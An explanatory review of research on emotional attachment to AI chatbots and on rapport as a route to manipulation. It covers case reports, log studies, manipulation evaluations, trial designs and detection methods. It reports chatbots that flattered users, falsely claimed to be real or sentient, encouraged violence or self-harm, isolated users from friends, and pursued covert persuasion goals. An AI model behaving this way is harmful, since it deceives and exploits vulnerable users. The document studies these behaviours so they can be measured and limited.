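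Among the study's conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when the user seemed attached to Claude. Raters judged attachment from remarks such as a user saying that Claude understood them better than anyone. Of the four risk factors studied, attachment and treating Claude as an authority had the strongest links with actual harm. Sharma and colleagues had suspected that attached users might put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests, and the result fits that idea.

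The link between attachment and harm also has other explanations. The team could detect harm only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, and people who feel close to a chatbot are probably more likely to come back and tell it how things went. The same model rated both attachment and harm from the same text, so an emotional conversation may have received high ratings for both. Lonely or distressed users may also be more prone to both attachment and bad decisions, as in the invented example of the 1,000 users.

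In most of the harmful conversations about beliefs, users looked for confirmation of what they already suspected, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. Claude wasn't trying to get them to do anything. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, potentially harmful ones got more approval than average, but approval was below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many already regretted it.

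### Logs from people who came to harm

The Anthropic sample covers ordinary use, in which serious harm is rare. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many joined the study through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

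The researchers read samples of the logs, listed 28 kinds of message and had a language model label every message. The model's labels matched the majority human label in 78% of the cases the researchers checked. Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of its messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages at the same point in a conversation. They continued for over 50% longer after claims of sentience. Affection may be a powerful way to keep people talking, but a user who is already in love is also likely to write romantic messages and stay for hours. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do so within its next few messages, so it was often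 reciprocating.

When users mentioned suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged them or pointed to help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted them in about 10%. It also sometimes encouraged thoughts of violence, though the paper gives two different rates for this, 17% and 33%.

These percentages do not apply to users in general. The team selected people who had come to harm, but it had no logs from similar people who had talked to a chatbot just as much without harm. If such logs contained as much flattery and romance, neither could explain why these 19 people became delusional. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of messages they labelled also occur in harmless conversations.

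### How many people have such bonds

Surveys suggest that emotional use is common, though estimates depend heavily on the question. The largest recent survey, by Gallup, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (described in Gault 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A US poll used a broader definition (cited in Boles 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). Moore and colleagues list several other surveys.

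| Group | Use of AI | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 22, 16 countries | Asking for advice | 68% | Gault |
| People aged 15 to 22, 16 countries | As a companion | 33% | Gault |
| US adults | Personal matters, such as relationship advice, romance or social connection | 27% | Boles |
| US adults | Mental health | 24% | Moore and colleagues |
| US adults | Social companionship | 16% | Moore and colleagues |
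| UK adults | Emotional purposes, every week | 8% | Moore and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Companionship, regularly | 52% | Moore and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Emotional support | 13% | Moore and colleagues |

The two figures for teenagers show how much the wording matters. Many people evidently treat a chatbot as company without relying on it when they are upset. In most countries in the Gallup survey, young people were most likely to give their AI companionship a medium rating. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than others, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonelier.

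Some people form a bond with a chatbot without looking for one. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (2026), Tait describes Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts who began by asking AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. She later fell in love with a persona of Claude, which she says "just kind of happened."

Psychologists disagree about whether to call people's bonds with chatbots attachment. In classic attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay near the other, turns to them for comfort in distress, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none had demonstrated a bond of this kind, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to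 AI chatbots*. They also found no proof of a distinct behavioural addiction.

The review is a useful warning against reading too much into a questionnaire, but it isn't evidence that true attachment never occurs. It describes its selection as non-exhaustive, and the records of the original search had not survived. A bond may also give a chatbot influence without serving all four functions. Someone who dreads losing a chatbot has a reason to please it, even if it gives them no confidence to explore the world.

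Distress at separation is the best documented of the four functions. De Freitas and other colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after two updates that changed how chatbots behaved. Boles reports that negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023. They rose from 20% to 33% after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the reportedly less warm GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users wrote that their companion was gone or had become someone else. However, people who post on such forums are probably among the most devoted users, and the negative posts include complaints about a worse product.

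### Five cases, and what each one proves

A single case can prove that something is possible but not show how often it happens, because nobody reports on the users who felt just as close to a chatbot and did nothing unusual. Case reports have no equivalent of Barker's workshop counts. Neither a case report nor a chat log can show what the person would have done without the bond.

Many claims about individual cases are still untested. In November 2025, for example, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for dependency, delusions and suicides. Chat logs can prove what a chatbot wrote, but a court still has to decide whether those messages caused the alleged harm.

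On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, who was carrying a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He said he was there to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion called Sarai, many of them romantic or sexual. When he told it he was an assassin, it said it was impressed, and it encouraged his plan. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years.

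The messages came out in court, so Sarai's encouragement is not in dispute, but it is much less clear that it made a difference. Chail had earlier applied for jobs that could have brought him close to the royal family, the judge found that he had wanted to kill before he became psychotic, and Sarai did not suggest the attack. The case shows that a companion chatbot will sometimes approve of a violent plan, as the chatbots in Moore's logs did, but it can't show whether disapproval would have stopped him.

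**The "Big sis Billie" case.** In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey with cognitive difficulties after a stroke, set out for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona on Facebook Messenger whom he believed to be a real woman. He fell on the way and later died of his injuries. Reuters reported the case that August, with messages his family had shared. In them, the chatbot flirted with him, repeatedly told him it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address.

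This is the clearest example of someone following a chatbot's suggestion with great harm to himself. His family tried to keep him at home, but he seems to have believed that a real woman was waiting for him, even though the chat carried a notice that the messages were AI-generated. His case therefore resembles romance fraud more than influence by an openly artificial friend. There is no evidence that anyone at Meta wanted the chatbot to lure users to a meeting, and the company had nothing to gain from one.

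**Blake Lemoine**, an engineer at Google, tested its language model LaMDA for bias. After months of conversations, he became convinced that it was sentient. In June 2022 he published an edited transcript and told the *Washington Post* about his belief. Google, which had already put him on leave, dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. In a farewell message to colleagues, he called LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asked them to look after it.

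Lemoine told *Wired* that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer and that he had invited one to his home. The request is known only from his account. The published transcript shows him raising the subject of sentience and asking LaMDA whether it wanted more people at Google to know about it, so the model may have followed his suggestion.

Even so, this is an early real example of the kind of insider safety researchers worry about. An employee with access to an unreleased model took its side against his employer and lost his job. He did not give anyone control of the model, and he said he acted on a religious and moral conviction. His affection for the model may have led to that conviction or followed from it.

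**The campaign to keep GPT-4o.** When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite another campaign to keep it.

Some of the protesters felt they had lost a partner. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), Lee, Bo and colleagues analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. These users found changes by AI companies more disruptive than disapproval from friends or the public. To preserve a companion, they wrote instructions describing its personality or moved it to another company's model.

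Others wanted GPT-4o back because they preferred its writing or had built their work around it, and nobody knows how much each group contributed to OpenAI's reversal. There is no evidence that GPT-4o organised the campaign, but attached users can act on a model's behalf without being asked. This matters for safety because a developer may one day need to withdraw a popular model quickly. OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that a company can still withdraw a model against its users' wishes.

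**"Parasitic" personas.** In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes a pattern she found by reading hundreds of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Around April 2025, users began to report that their chatbot, often GPT-4o, had "awakened" as a persona with mystical ideas about spirals and consciousness. Some then campaigned for AI rights or posted prompts meant to awaken the same persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez calls the personas parasitic because they seem to spread through their users, sometimes harming them.

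The posts are public, so there is little doubt that the pattern exists, but Lopez's interpretation of it is much less certain. She went looking for such accounts, so her search can't establish how common they are, and she mostly saw what users chose to publish. In one of Moore's logs, a user similarly pasted the same text into many conversations to bring a persona back. The chatbot had written the text, but only because the user had asked for it.

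The personas could spread without any model intending it. A chain letter with instructions to copy it will outlast one without them. Similarly, if a few personas happen to produce text that fond users want to share, those are the ones other people will encounter.

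## Measuring the effect of rapport in evaluations of manipulation

Measuring the effect of rapport requires real people and random assignment, so case reports, chat logs and simulated users can't do it. Google DeepMind randomly assigned real people in an evaluation of manipulation that it released in March 2026, although it didn't set out to study rapport.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first rated their opinion on a question, such as whether police should use live facial recognition, from 0 to 100.

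About a third of the participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, its instructions told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, the researchers did not tell it to manipulate anyone, and they told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

Participants then gave their opinion again and made two decisions. The first was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second involved their bonus. In the policy studies, they could donate some of it to a campaign group. In finance, they could stake an extra £1 on the investment plan they had drawn up, with a chance of doubling or halving it. In health, they could give up part of the bonus for a trial supply of a food supplement. The campaign groups, investment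 funds and supplements were all invented.

These results combine all three countries. "Switched sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
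| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance | Staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health | Paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had the most influence in finance, the only subject in which it detectably changed what people did with money. But people staked the bonus on their own final plan, so talking the decision through may simply have made them more confident. The difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, the model did better than the cards only at getting people to switch sides, and only when instructed to manipulate. One reason may be that the health cards, which looked like focus group reviews, were more persuasive than the cards on the other subjects.

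Results in India often differed from those in the other two countries. On policy and health, participants there were more likely to make commitments, but their existing opinions strengthened less often. Test results from one country are therefore a poor guide to results in another.

### More manipulation, but not reliably more influence

To measure propensity, the researchers had a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false promises. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Yet the two versions got almost the same share of people to sign and to donate. Across all three subjects and four kinds of outcome, the version with instructions to manipulate did detectably better in three of twelve comparisons, all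 about opinions.

The automatic scoring is a weak point because it was only 57% accurate on a set chosen to contain difficult cases, though it was about 95% accurate on clear examples. Scoring mistakes would make any link between particular cues and their effects harder to detect. But they can't explain why the two versions had such similar results, because that comparison depends on random assignment, not on the scores.

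The evaluation's eight cues do not include rapport. An earlier taxonomy from the same company, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treats "trust and rapport" as a separate mechanism of persuasion. That mechanism includes flattery, mirroring, appeals to shared interests, and statements about the relationship, such as claims to depend on the user emotionally. The evaluation scored none of these. Akbulut and colleagues chose the cues after consulting outside experts on which ones most threaten people's ability to deliberate.

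A few of the cues concern relationships. Guilt probably works best between people who are close. "Othering" sets up a group that the user and the model can both disparage, and sowing doubt about the people around a user could weaken outside ties, which seemed to matter a great deal in Galanter's study of religious workshops. People changed their opinions less often in conversations with appeals to guilt or fear, and more often when conversations included othering or doubt about their surroundings. The researchers found no significant link between any cue and what people did.

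These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. An appeal to guilt may also be weak or irritating from a stranger but not from a companion the user has known for six weeks.

The participants had only just started talking to the model, and some exchanged only five messages each way with it. The closest thing to a measure of liking was a question about how much they had enjoyed the conversation. They enjoyed the health conversations least, and the model had the least influence there, as one would expect if liking increases influence. But its influence was greatest in the finance conversations, which they enjoyed slightly less than the policy ones.

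Participants also never had to refuse the model a favour. It argued for a policy, a fund or a supplement, and the researchers offered the petition and the other choices afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing. In DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind has released the materials, so other researchers could adapt the method to include a relationship between the participant and the model.

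### A trial that isolates rapport

A trial of the rapport effect could go as follows:

1. Researchers randomly assign people to four weeks with a relationship-seeking model or four weeks with a neutral one. Both groups have the same number of sessions, of the same length.
2. The day before the request, everyone answers questions about how close they feel to the model.
3. On the last day, both models make the same request in the same prewritten words. Agreeing has a cost that the person can see.
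4. The researchers record what people do.
5. A month later, they ask whether people regret their decision and whether they miss the model.

The first step is feasible, since Kirk and colleagues have already done it with about 2,000 people. It is harder to design a neutral period in which people don't grow closer to the model. Akbulut and colleagues found in a five-day trial of personal advice that people grew closer even to a chatbot that remembered nothing about them. The neutral group should therefore use its model for impersonal tasks such as planning trips, though its members will probably still become a little attached. If they do, the trial will measure only the effect of the other group's additional closeness, and so understate the full effect of closeness.

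A third group could meet the relationship-seeking model for the first time on the last day. They would see the same warm manner as the first group, but without having spent four weeks with the model. If they agreed to the request as often as the first group did, the model's manner that day would be enough to explain the result, and the relationship would have added nothing.

The request should have little to recommend it, unlike a request to donate to charity. For example, participants could be asked to spend £2 of a £5 bonus on a subscription they have no use for, which the researchers would refund afterwards. The researchers should first try the request on a small group and adjust it until about one person in five agrees, because rapport can't have much measurable effect on a request that everyone accepts or everyone refuses.

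*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) includes a step that would be useful in a trial of rapport. Participants chose a product and decided whether to keep it or take cash. The researchers then revealed which products were sponsored and let people change that decision. In a trial of rapport, this step would show how many people want their money back once they know that the model was instructed to ask for it. People who would still agree have less reason to feel manipulated than those who wouldn't.

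Recording actions instead of opinions or intentions matters because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that change opinions most are not the ones that change actions most. They counted a signature as an action only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and submitted the form.

The researchers also need to count everyone they assigned, including those who leave. Suppose that 20% of people would agree to the request whichever model they used, and that 10% of the 1,500 people in the relationship group quit because they find the model cloying. If everyone who quit would have refused, 300 of the remaining 1,350 people agree, or 22.2%. The trial would then appear to show a rapport effect of about two percentage points when there is none. Drop-out on this scale is normal. About 10% of participants left the five-day advice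 trial after their first session, and 19% of those whom Velez and colleagues randomly assigned did not complete the final survey. Drop-out did not differ detectably between groups in either trial, but neither trial compared a warm model with a cool one.

Velez and colleagues had also planned a second survey of opinions four weeks after the first, but dropped it because the initial effect was so small. That saved money, but in a trial of rapport the follow-up would be worth keeping even if the request failed, because regret and attachment may take time to show.

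### How many people it takes

The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. A standard approximation is:

**people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is the share who comply after neutral use, and p₂ is the share who comply after the relationship. The factor 7.85 assumes the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a rise from 20% to 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

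| Comply after neutral use | Comply after a relationship | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. The five-day advice trial had about 330 people in each group, which was enough to detect a ten-point rise from 20%, but it would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a five-point rise.

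The last row is the example of the 50 insiders, in which rapport raised the chance of granting an improper request from 1% to 3%. A trial could detect this rise with surprisingly few people, because results vary less when nearly everyone refuses. But the finding would depend on about 8 people agreeing without rapport and 23 agreeing with it, so a few participants who misunderstood the request could spoil it.

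A developer may be more interested in showing that its model's rapport effect is small. "We found no significant effect" is not enough for that, since a tiny trial will hardly ever find one. What matters is the range of effects that the data leave open. Suppose that 20% comply in both groups, with 1,500 people in each. The 95% interval around the difference of zero is then:

**±1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,500) ≈ ±0.029**

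The developer could then say that the rapport effect is unlikely to exceed about three percentage points, at least for this model and this request after four weeks. With 100 people in each group, the interval would be ±11 points, and the developer could conclude very little from the same null result.

Intervals several points wide are realistic. In a study of 2,566 people, Velez and colleagues estimated that covert argument shifted support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Whether an upper limit of 3.7 points is reassuring depends on the number of users. Narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 12,300 people per group.

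### Does rapport amplify manipulation?

Rapport might make any request more successful, or it might be especially useful to a manipulator. To find out, researchers could give half of each group a plain request and the other half a manipulative one that adds, for example, false urgency or an appeal to guilt. These invented results show what amplification would look like:

| Wording of the request | Comply after neutral use | Comply after a relationship | Rapport effect |
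|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Manipulative | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

Manipulative wording alone raises compliance by five points, from 20% to 25%, and so does rapport alone. If the two effects simply added up, 30% would comply when both were present, but 35% do. The extra five points are the interaction, the amount by which rapport increases the effect of manipulation.

An interaction is harder to detect than an ordinary effect because it is a difference between two differences. It depends on four percentages instead of two, and the random error in each of them adds to the uncertainty of the result:

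**people per group = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 2,400**

Detecting this interaction takes about 9,600 people across four groups, compared with about 2,200 to detect a simple rise from 20% to 25%. If researchers put only 1,090 people in each of the four groups, they would miss the interaction about half of the time and might then report that rapport doesn't amplify manipulation.

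A trial of 9,600 people would be expensive but possible. Paying each person for twenty ten-minute sessions would cost about $67 at $20 an hour, the rate DeepMind paid in its advice trial. The total would be roughly $640,000, excluding staff and the cost of running the models. According to Gausen, AISI has already studied nearly 100,000 people, although only about 3,500 of them were in its month-long research on relationships.

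A cheaper plan is to test the simple effect of rapport first, using a plain request. If the upper end of its interval is very low, there would be less reason to run the larger trial, but still some, because rapport might have an effect only when the request is manipulative.

### Averages and tails

An average can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that 1% of the relationship group, or 15 people out of 1,500, become so attached that their chance of agreeing rises from 20% to 80%, while nobody else changes. The group's average would rise by 0.6 points, which is far inside the interval of ±3 points, so the trial would not detect the effect.

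Rarer outcomes may not appear at all. If one user in 10,000 would do something seriously harmful for a chatbot they had grown close to, a group of 1,500 has a 14% chance of including at least one such person. Among a billion users, there would be 100,000. Even if none of the 1,500 did anything seriously harmful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 500, or two million people in a billion.

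Researchers can safely compare only groups that they define before the trial begins. The people who are most attached at the end may have been lonelier or more trusting from the start, as in the invented example of the 1,000 users, so comparing them with the rest wouldn't isolate the effect of rapport. Researchers could instead measure loneliness at the outset and then test whether the rapport effect is larger among the loneliest tenth of participants. But this is also a test for an interaction, so it needs a lot of people. Researchers would have to recruit many more lonely people than a random sample contains, and lonely people are the group they have most reason to protect.

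For the rarest harms, no affordable trial is large enough, and only records of real use cover enough people.

### Simulated users, small requests and paid participants

Every practical evaluation replaces part of the real situation with something safer or cheaper, and the cheapest option is to simulate the user. Gausen says that most evaluations of influence rely on automated tests, which developers can repeat for each new model. But influence also depends on who the user is, the setting and how long the conversation lasts, so she considers randomised trials with people the gold standard.

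DeepMind's evaluation shows that results with simulated and real users can differ widely, even when measuring the model's own behaviour. With simulated users, 64.5% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model had instructions to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only a covert goal. Both rates are more than twice those with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because simulated participants behave differently in conversation. They also point out that researchers can give a model harsher instructions when no real person will read its replies, which may account for some of the gap. Simulated users are still good enough for a first check.

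The second replacement is a harmless request. Participants know that a university or a large company is unlikely to let them lose their savings, so they may agree to things that they would refuse at home. The neutral group has the same reassurance, which removes only some of the bias. When people believe that nothing is at stake, closeness may matter less because they would have agreed anyway, or more because they don't stop to think.

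Researchers could learn more by randomly varying whether people are asked to give up 50 pence, £2 or £5. If rapport multiplied the odds of agreeing by about the same factor at every price, it would be more plausible that it also works on larger requests. If the effect had vanished by £5, it would be hard to argue that it returns at £5,000. Either way, losing a bonus is too different from losing savings for a trial to settle the question. King writes that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test more serious situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.

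Paid participants are the third replacement. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, or fewer than one in a thousand. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. People who are paid to talk to a chatbot may keep using one they would otherwise have dropped after two days, so a trial may include relationships that would never have formed. But people may also feel less for a chatbot when talking to it is a job. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The participants least like real companion users are probably those who would never have opened a companion app. Researchers can at least ask about this beforehand and report that group's results separately.

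### The ethics of making people attached

A trial of rapport can harm participants more than most experiments on persuasion, where the worst likely outcome is a changed opinion that the researchers can correct. It has to create a bond, use it and then end it. Kirk's team estimated that a relationship-seeking AI leads to one extra case of possible dependency for every 23 people who use it. In a trial of 9,600 people, with half of them using such an AI, that would mean about 210 extra cases, most of them probably mild.

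Millions of people already use warm chatbots with no ethics committee involved, and a trial could show how to make those products safer. That is a good reason to run one, but it doesn't justify treating the participants as ordinary customers, because researchers would have arranged for them to form a bond with the chatbot.

Some safeguards are already common. During a two-day pilot of the advice trial with 119 people, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations and changed its instructions before the main trial. Participants in DeepMind's manipulation studies had to watch a video explaining the deception and then pass a quiz on it. Velez and colleagues warned people beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information. A similar warning in a trial of rapport would probably make participants more guarded and reduce the measured effect, which seems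 acceptable for the sake of honest consent.

A debriefing is harder when the participant has become fond of the model. Learning that a companion of four weeks had instructions to be affectionate and then ask for money could hurt much more than learning that a fitness supplement never existed. The researchers would need to follow up with people who took it badly, and perhaps let them end the conversations gradually. They could also exclude anyone who is severely depressed or isolated, though the trial would then provide less evidence about the people most likely to be at risk.

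Researchers could instead avoid creating any attachment by recruiting adults who already have an AI companion. They would randomly decide whether a small, refundable request comes from that companion or from an assistant the person has never used. As in Burger and Petty's experiment, only the requester changes. The relationships would be months or years old, which no trial could arrange, and nobody would have to lose a companion at the end. However, this design isolates the effect of closeness less well, because a companion also differs from a new assistant in familiarity and style. Researchers would probably also need help from the companies that run the apps, since they control what a companion sends to its user.

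## Detecting and limiting influence through rapport

A trial can estimate how much rapport adds to a model's influence on average, but a company that wants to protect its users also has to find the particular conversations in which a model, or someone using it, is exploiting a user's trust. This is difficult because manipulative and harmless friendships consist of much the same messages, such as asking how someone slept. A reviewer who read any one of the woman's evening conversations with her chatbot would probably find nothing wrong. Even the request to install an app looks suspicious only to someone who knows about the six weeks before it.

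### Filters that judge one message at a time

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested whether three widely used content filters could detect romance-baiting. For ethical reasons, the researchers could not send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues. Each covered seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Three experts on these scams checked a random 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers also generated other scams and ordinary chats for comparison. A dialogue counted as flagged if a filter flagged even one message.

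| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

None of the filters flagged a romance-baiting dialogue for the right reason. OpenAI's filter, for instance, flagged a fond remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard was good at catching tax scams, which use threats and urgency, but it had no such cues to detect in a week of friendly talk.

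The 18.8% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a filter has many chances to make a mistake in a dialogue of about 280 turns. If the mistakes are independent, misjudging one message in 1,300 is enough to flag about a fifth of the dialogues. At 40 turns a day, the same error rate would flag practically every affectionate user within a year.

The dialogues were synthetic, and newer filters may do better. But any filter that judges messages separately will have the same difficulty, because each message is unobjectionable on its own. Users also cannot count on the model to warn them, since the commercial models Gressel's team tested did not disclose that they were AI.

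### What to look for across weeks

Gressel and colleagues propose analysing how a whole conversation develops, for instance by looking for a rapid rise in intimacy followed by a turn to money. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns* (Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes other patterns that a detector could look for. It draws on interviews and diaries from people in romantic relationships with AI, the full ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations with Character.ai personas. It does not measure how common the patterns are.

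| Signal | What a detector could count | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Growing reliance | Decisions the user brings to the chatbot, and how often they act without checking elsewhere | The advice has been good |
| Discouragement of outside ties | Replies that run down friends or family, or present the chatbot as the only one who understands | The user is leaving an abusive partner |
| Requests that follow disclosure | Requests made soon after the user confides something painful | The chatbot is suggesting a doctor |

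Discouragement of outside ties is probably the easiest signal to detect, because it appears in the chatbot's own words. In one of Hiniker's examples, a chatbot told a user that cutting off contact without explanation can be "a necessary boundary" and then drafted a message to end the relationship. This signal is worth taking seriously because, in Galanter's study of religious workshops, the people who joined had weaker outside ties than those who left late.

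Growing reliance is much more ambiguous. A person who asks a chatbot about more and more things may have found it useful. The change is more worrying when the user stops asking anyone else, but a chat log shows only the user's conversations with the chatbot.

Requests that follow disclosure come closest to the woman's case. A company could measure them with a simple ratio:

**request ratio = share of evenings with a request after a disclosure ÷ share of evenings with a request otherwise**

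Suppose a chatbot asks users for something on 6% of the evenings when they have confided in it and on 2% of other evenings. This threefold difference suggests that the chatbot, or the person who wrote its instructions, is choosing moments when users are open. The count should include only requests that benefit someone other than the user, or it will mostly pick up good advice. Hiniker and colleagues saw chatbots make such requests, asking users to do chores to earn money for the chatbots or to change schools to be closer to them.

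All three signals require a company to connect conversations from different days. Sharma and colleagues examined each Claude conversation separately, so a similar analysis would treat the woman's six weeks as some 40 unrelated chats. Connecting them means keeping and analysing a long record of someone's private life, which would also be very useful to a manipulator.

False alarms are the other obstacle. In an invented example, one long-term user in 1,000 is the target of manipulation, and a detector catches 90% of these cases but wrongly flags 5% of the other users. Among a million such users, it would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 49,950, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other users, about half of its alarms would be false.

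A company can avoid much of this problem by looking for manipulative models instead of manipulated users. If one version of a chatbot has a request ratio of 1 and the next has a ratio of 3 over a million conversations, the company can investigate the change without deciding whether any particular user is a victim. This would work well for a fault introduced in training, but badly for a single fraudster using the model to court twenty people, because those conversations would barely affect the average.

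### Warning users during the conversation

Another approach is to show users what the chatbot is doing and let them judge. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 488 US adults who asked an AI for advice. The AI had secret instructions to steer them towards a harmful belief. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards risky decisions.

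About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the AI's third reply to warn them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the suspect phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

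People's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale without the warnings, but only 3.3 points with them. This reduction is large, and random assignment makes it fairly certain that the interface caused it.

DISARM's tags came from the AI's own plan, in which the AI had to state which tactic it was about to use. A real manipulator won't label its tactics, so a real tool that depends on labels would need a classifier that doesn't yet exist. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs at all (0.01 to 0.11).

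The experiment also provides no false alarm rate, because every participant talked to a manipulative AI and the warning was always justified. An interface that made people distrust any chatbot, even an honest one, would have produced the same result. To rule this out, the researchers would need to give some people an honest assistant with mistaken tags and see whether they rejected good advice. Another group could receive only the initial warning, to show whether the tags add anything.

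Warnings changed what people thought of the AI more than what they planned to do. Trust in its intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, while their intention to follow its advice fell less relative to the spread of answers. People who saw the warnings went along with the conversation without resistance in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the AI's motives in only 4.6%. These people had known the AI for a few minutes. Someone who had confided in it for months would have more reason to dismiss a warning, as some romance fraud victims do even when they learn the truth.

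Without a tool, people notice some manipulative tactics much more readily than others. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people aged 18 to 29 a manipulative reply and a neutral one in each of 11 scenarios and asked whether anything seemed manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one objected to a chatbot that turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations, but only 17 noticed excessive flattery. Several participants took praise and agreement for ordinary politeness, which suggests that the tactics closest to rapport are among the hardest to recognise.

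The paper gives two overall recognition rates that don't match: 310 of 374 cases (83%) and an average of about 7.5 scenarios out of 11 (68%). The interviewer explained the tactic to people who had missed it, so the higher figure may include some who agreed only afterwards. Both figures probably overstate what people would notice in daily life, where nobody asks them to compare a manipulative reply with a neutral one. A high recognition rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a person who suspected every reply would score 100%.

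In 57 of the 310 cases where people recognized the manipulation, they preferred the manipulative reply anyway. One participant described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Warning users about charm is of little use when they have already noticed it and enjoy it.

### Limits that developers set

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", a threshold above which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably result.

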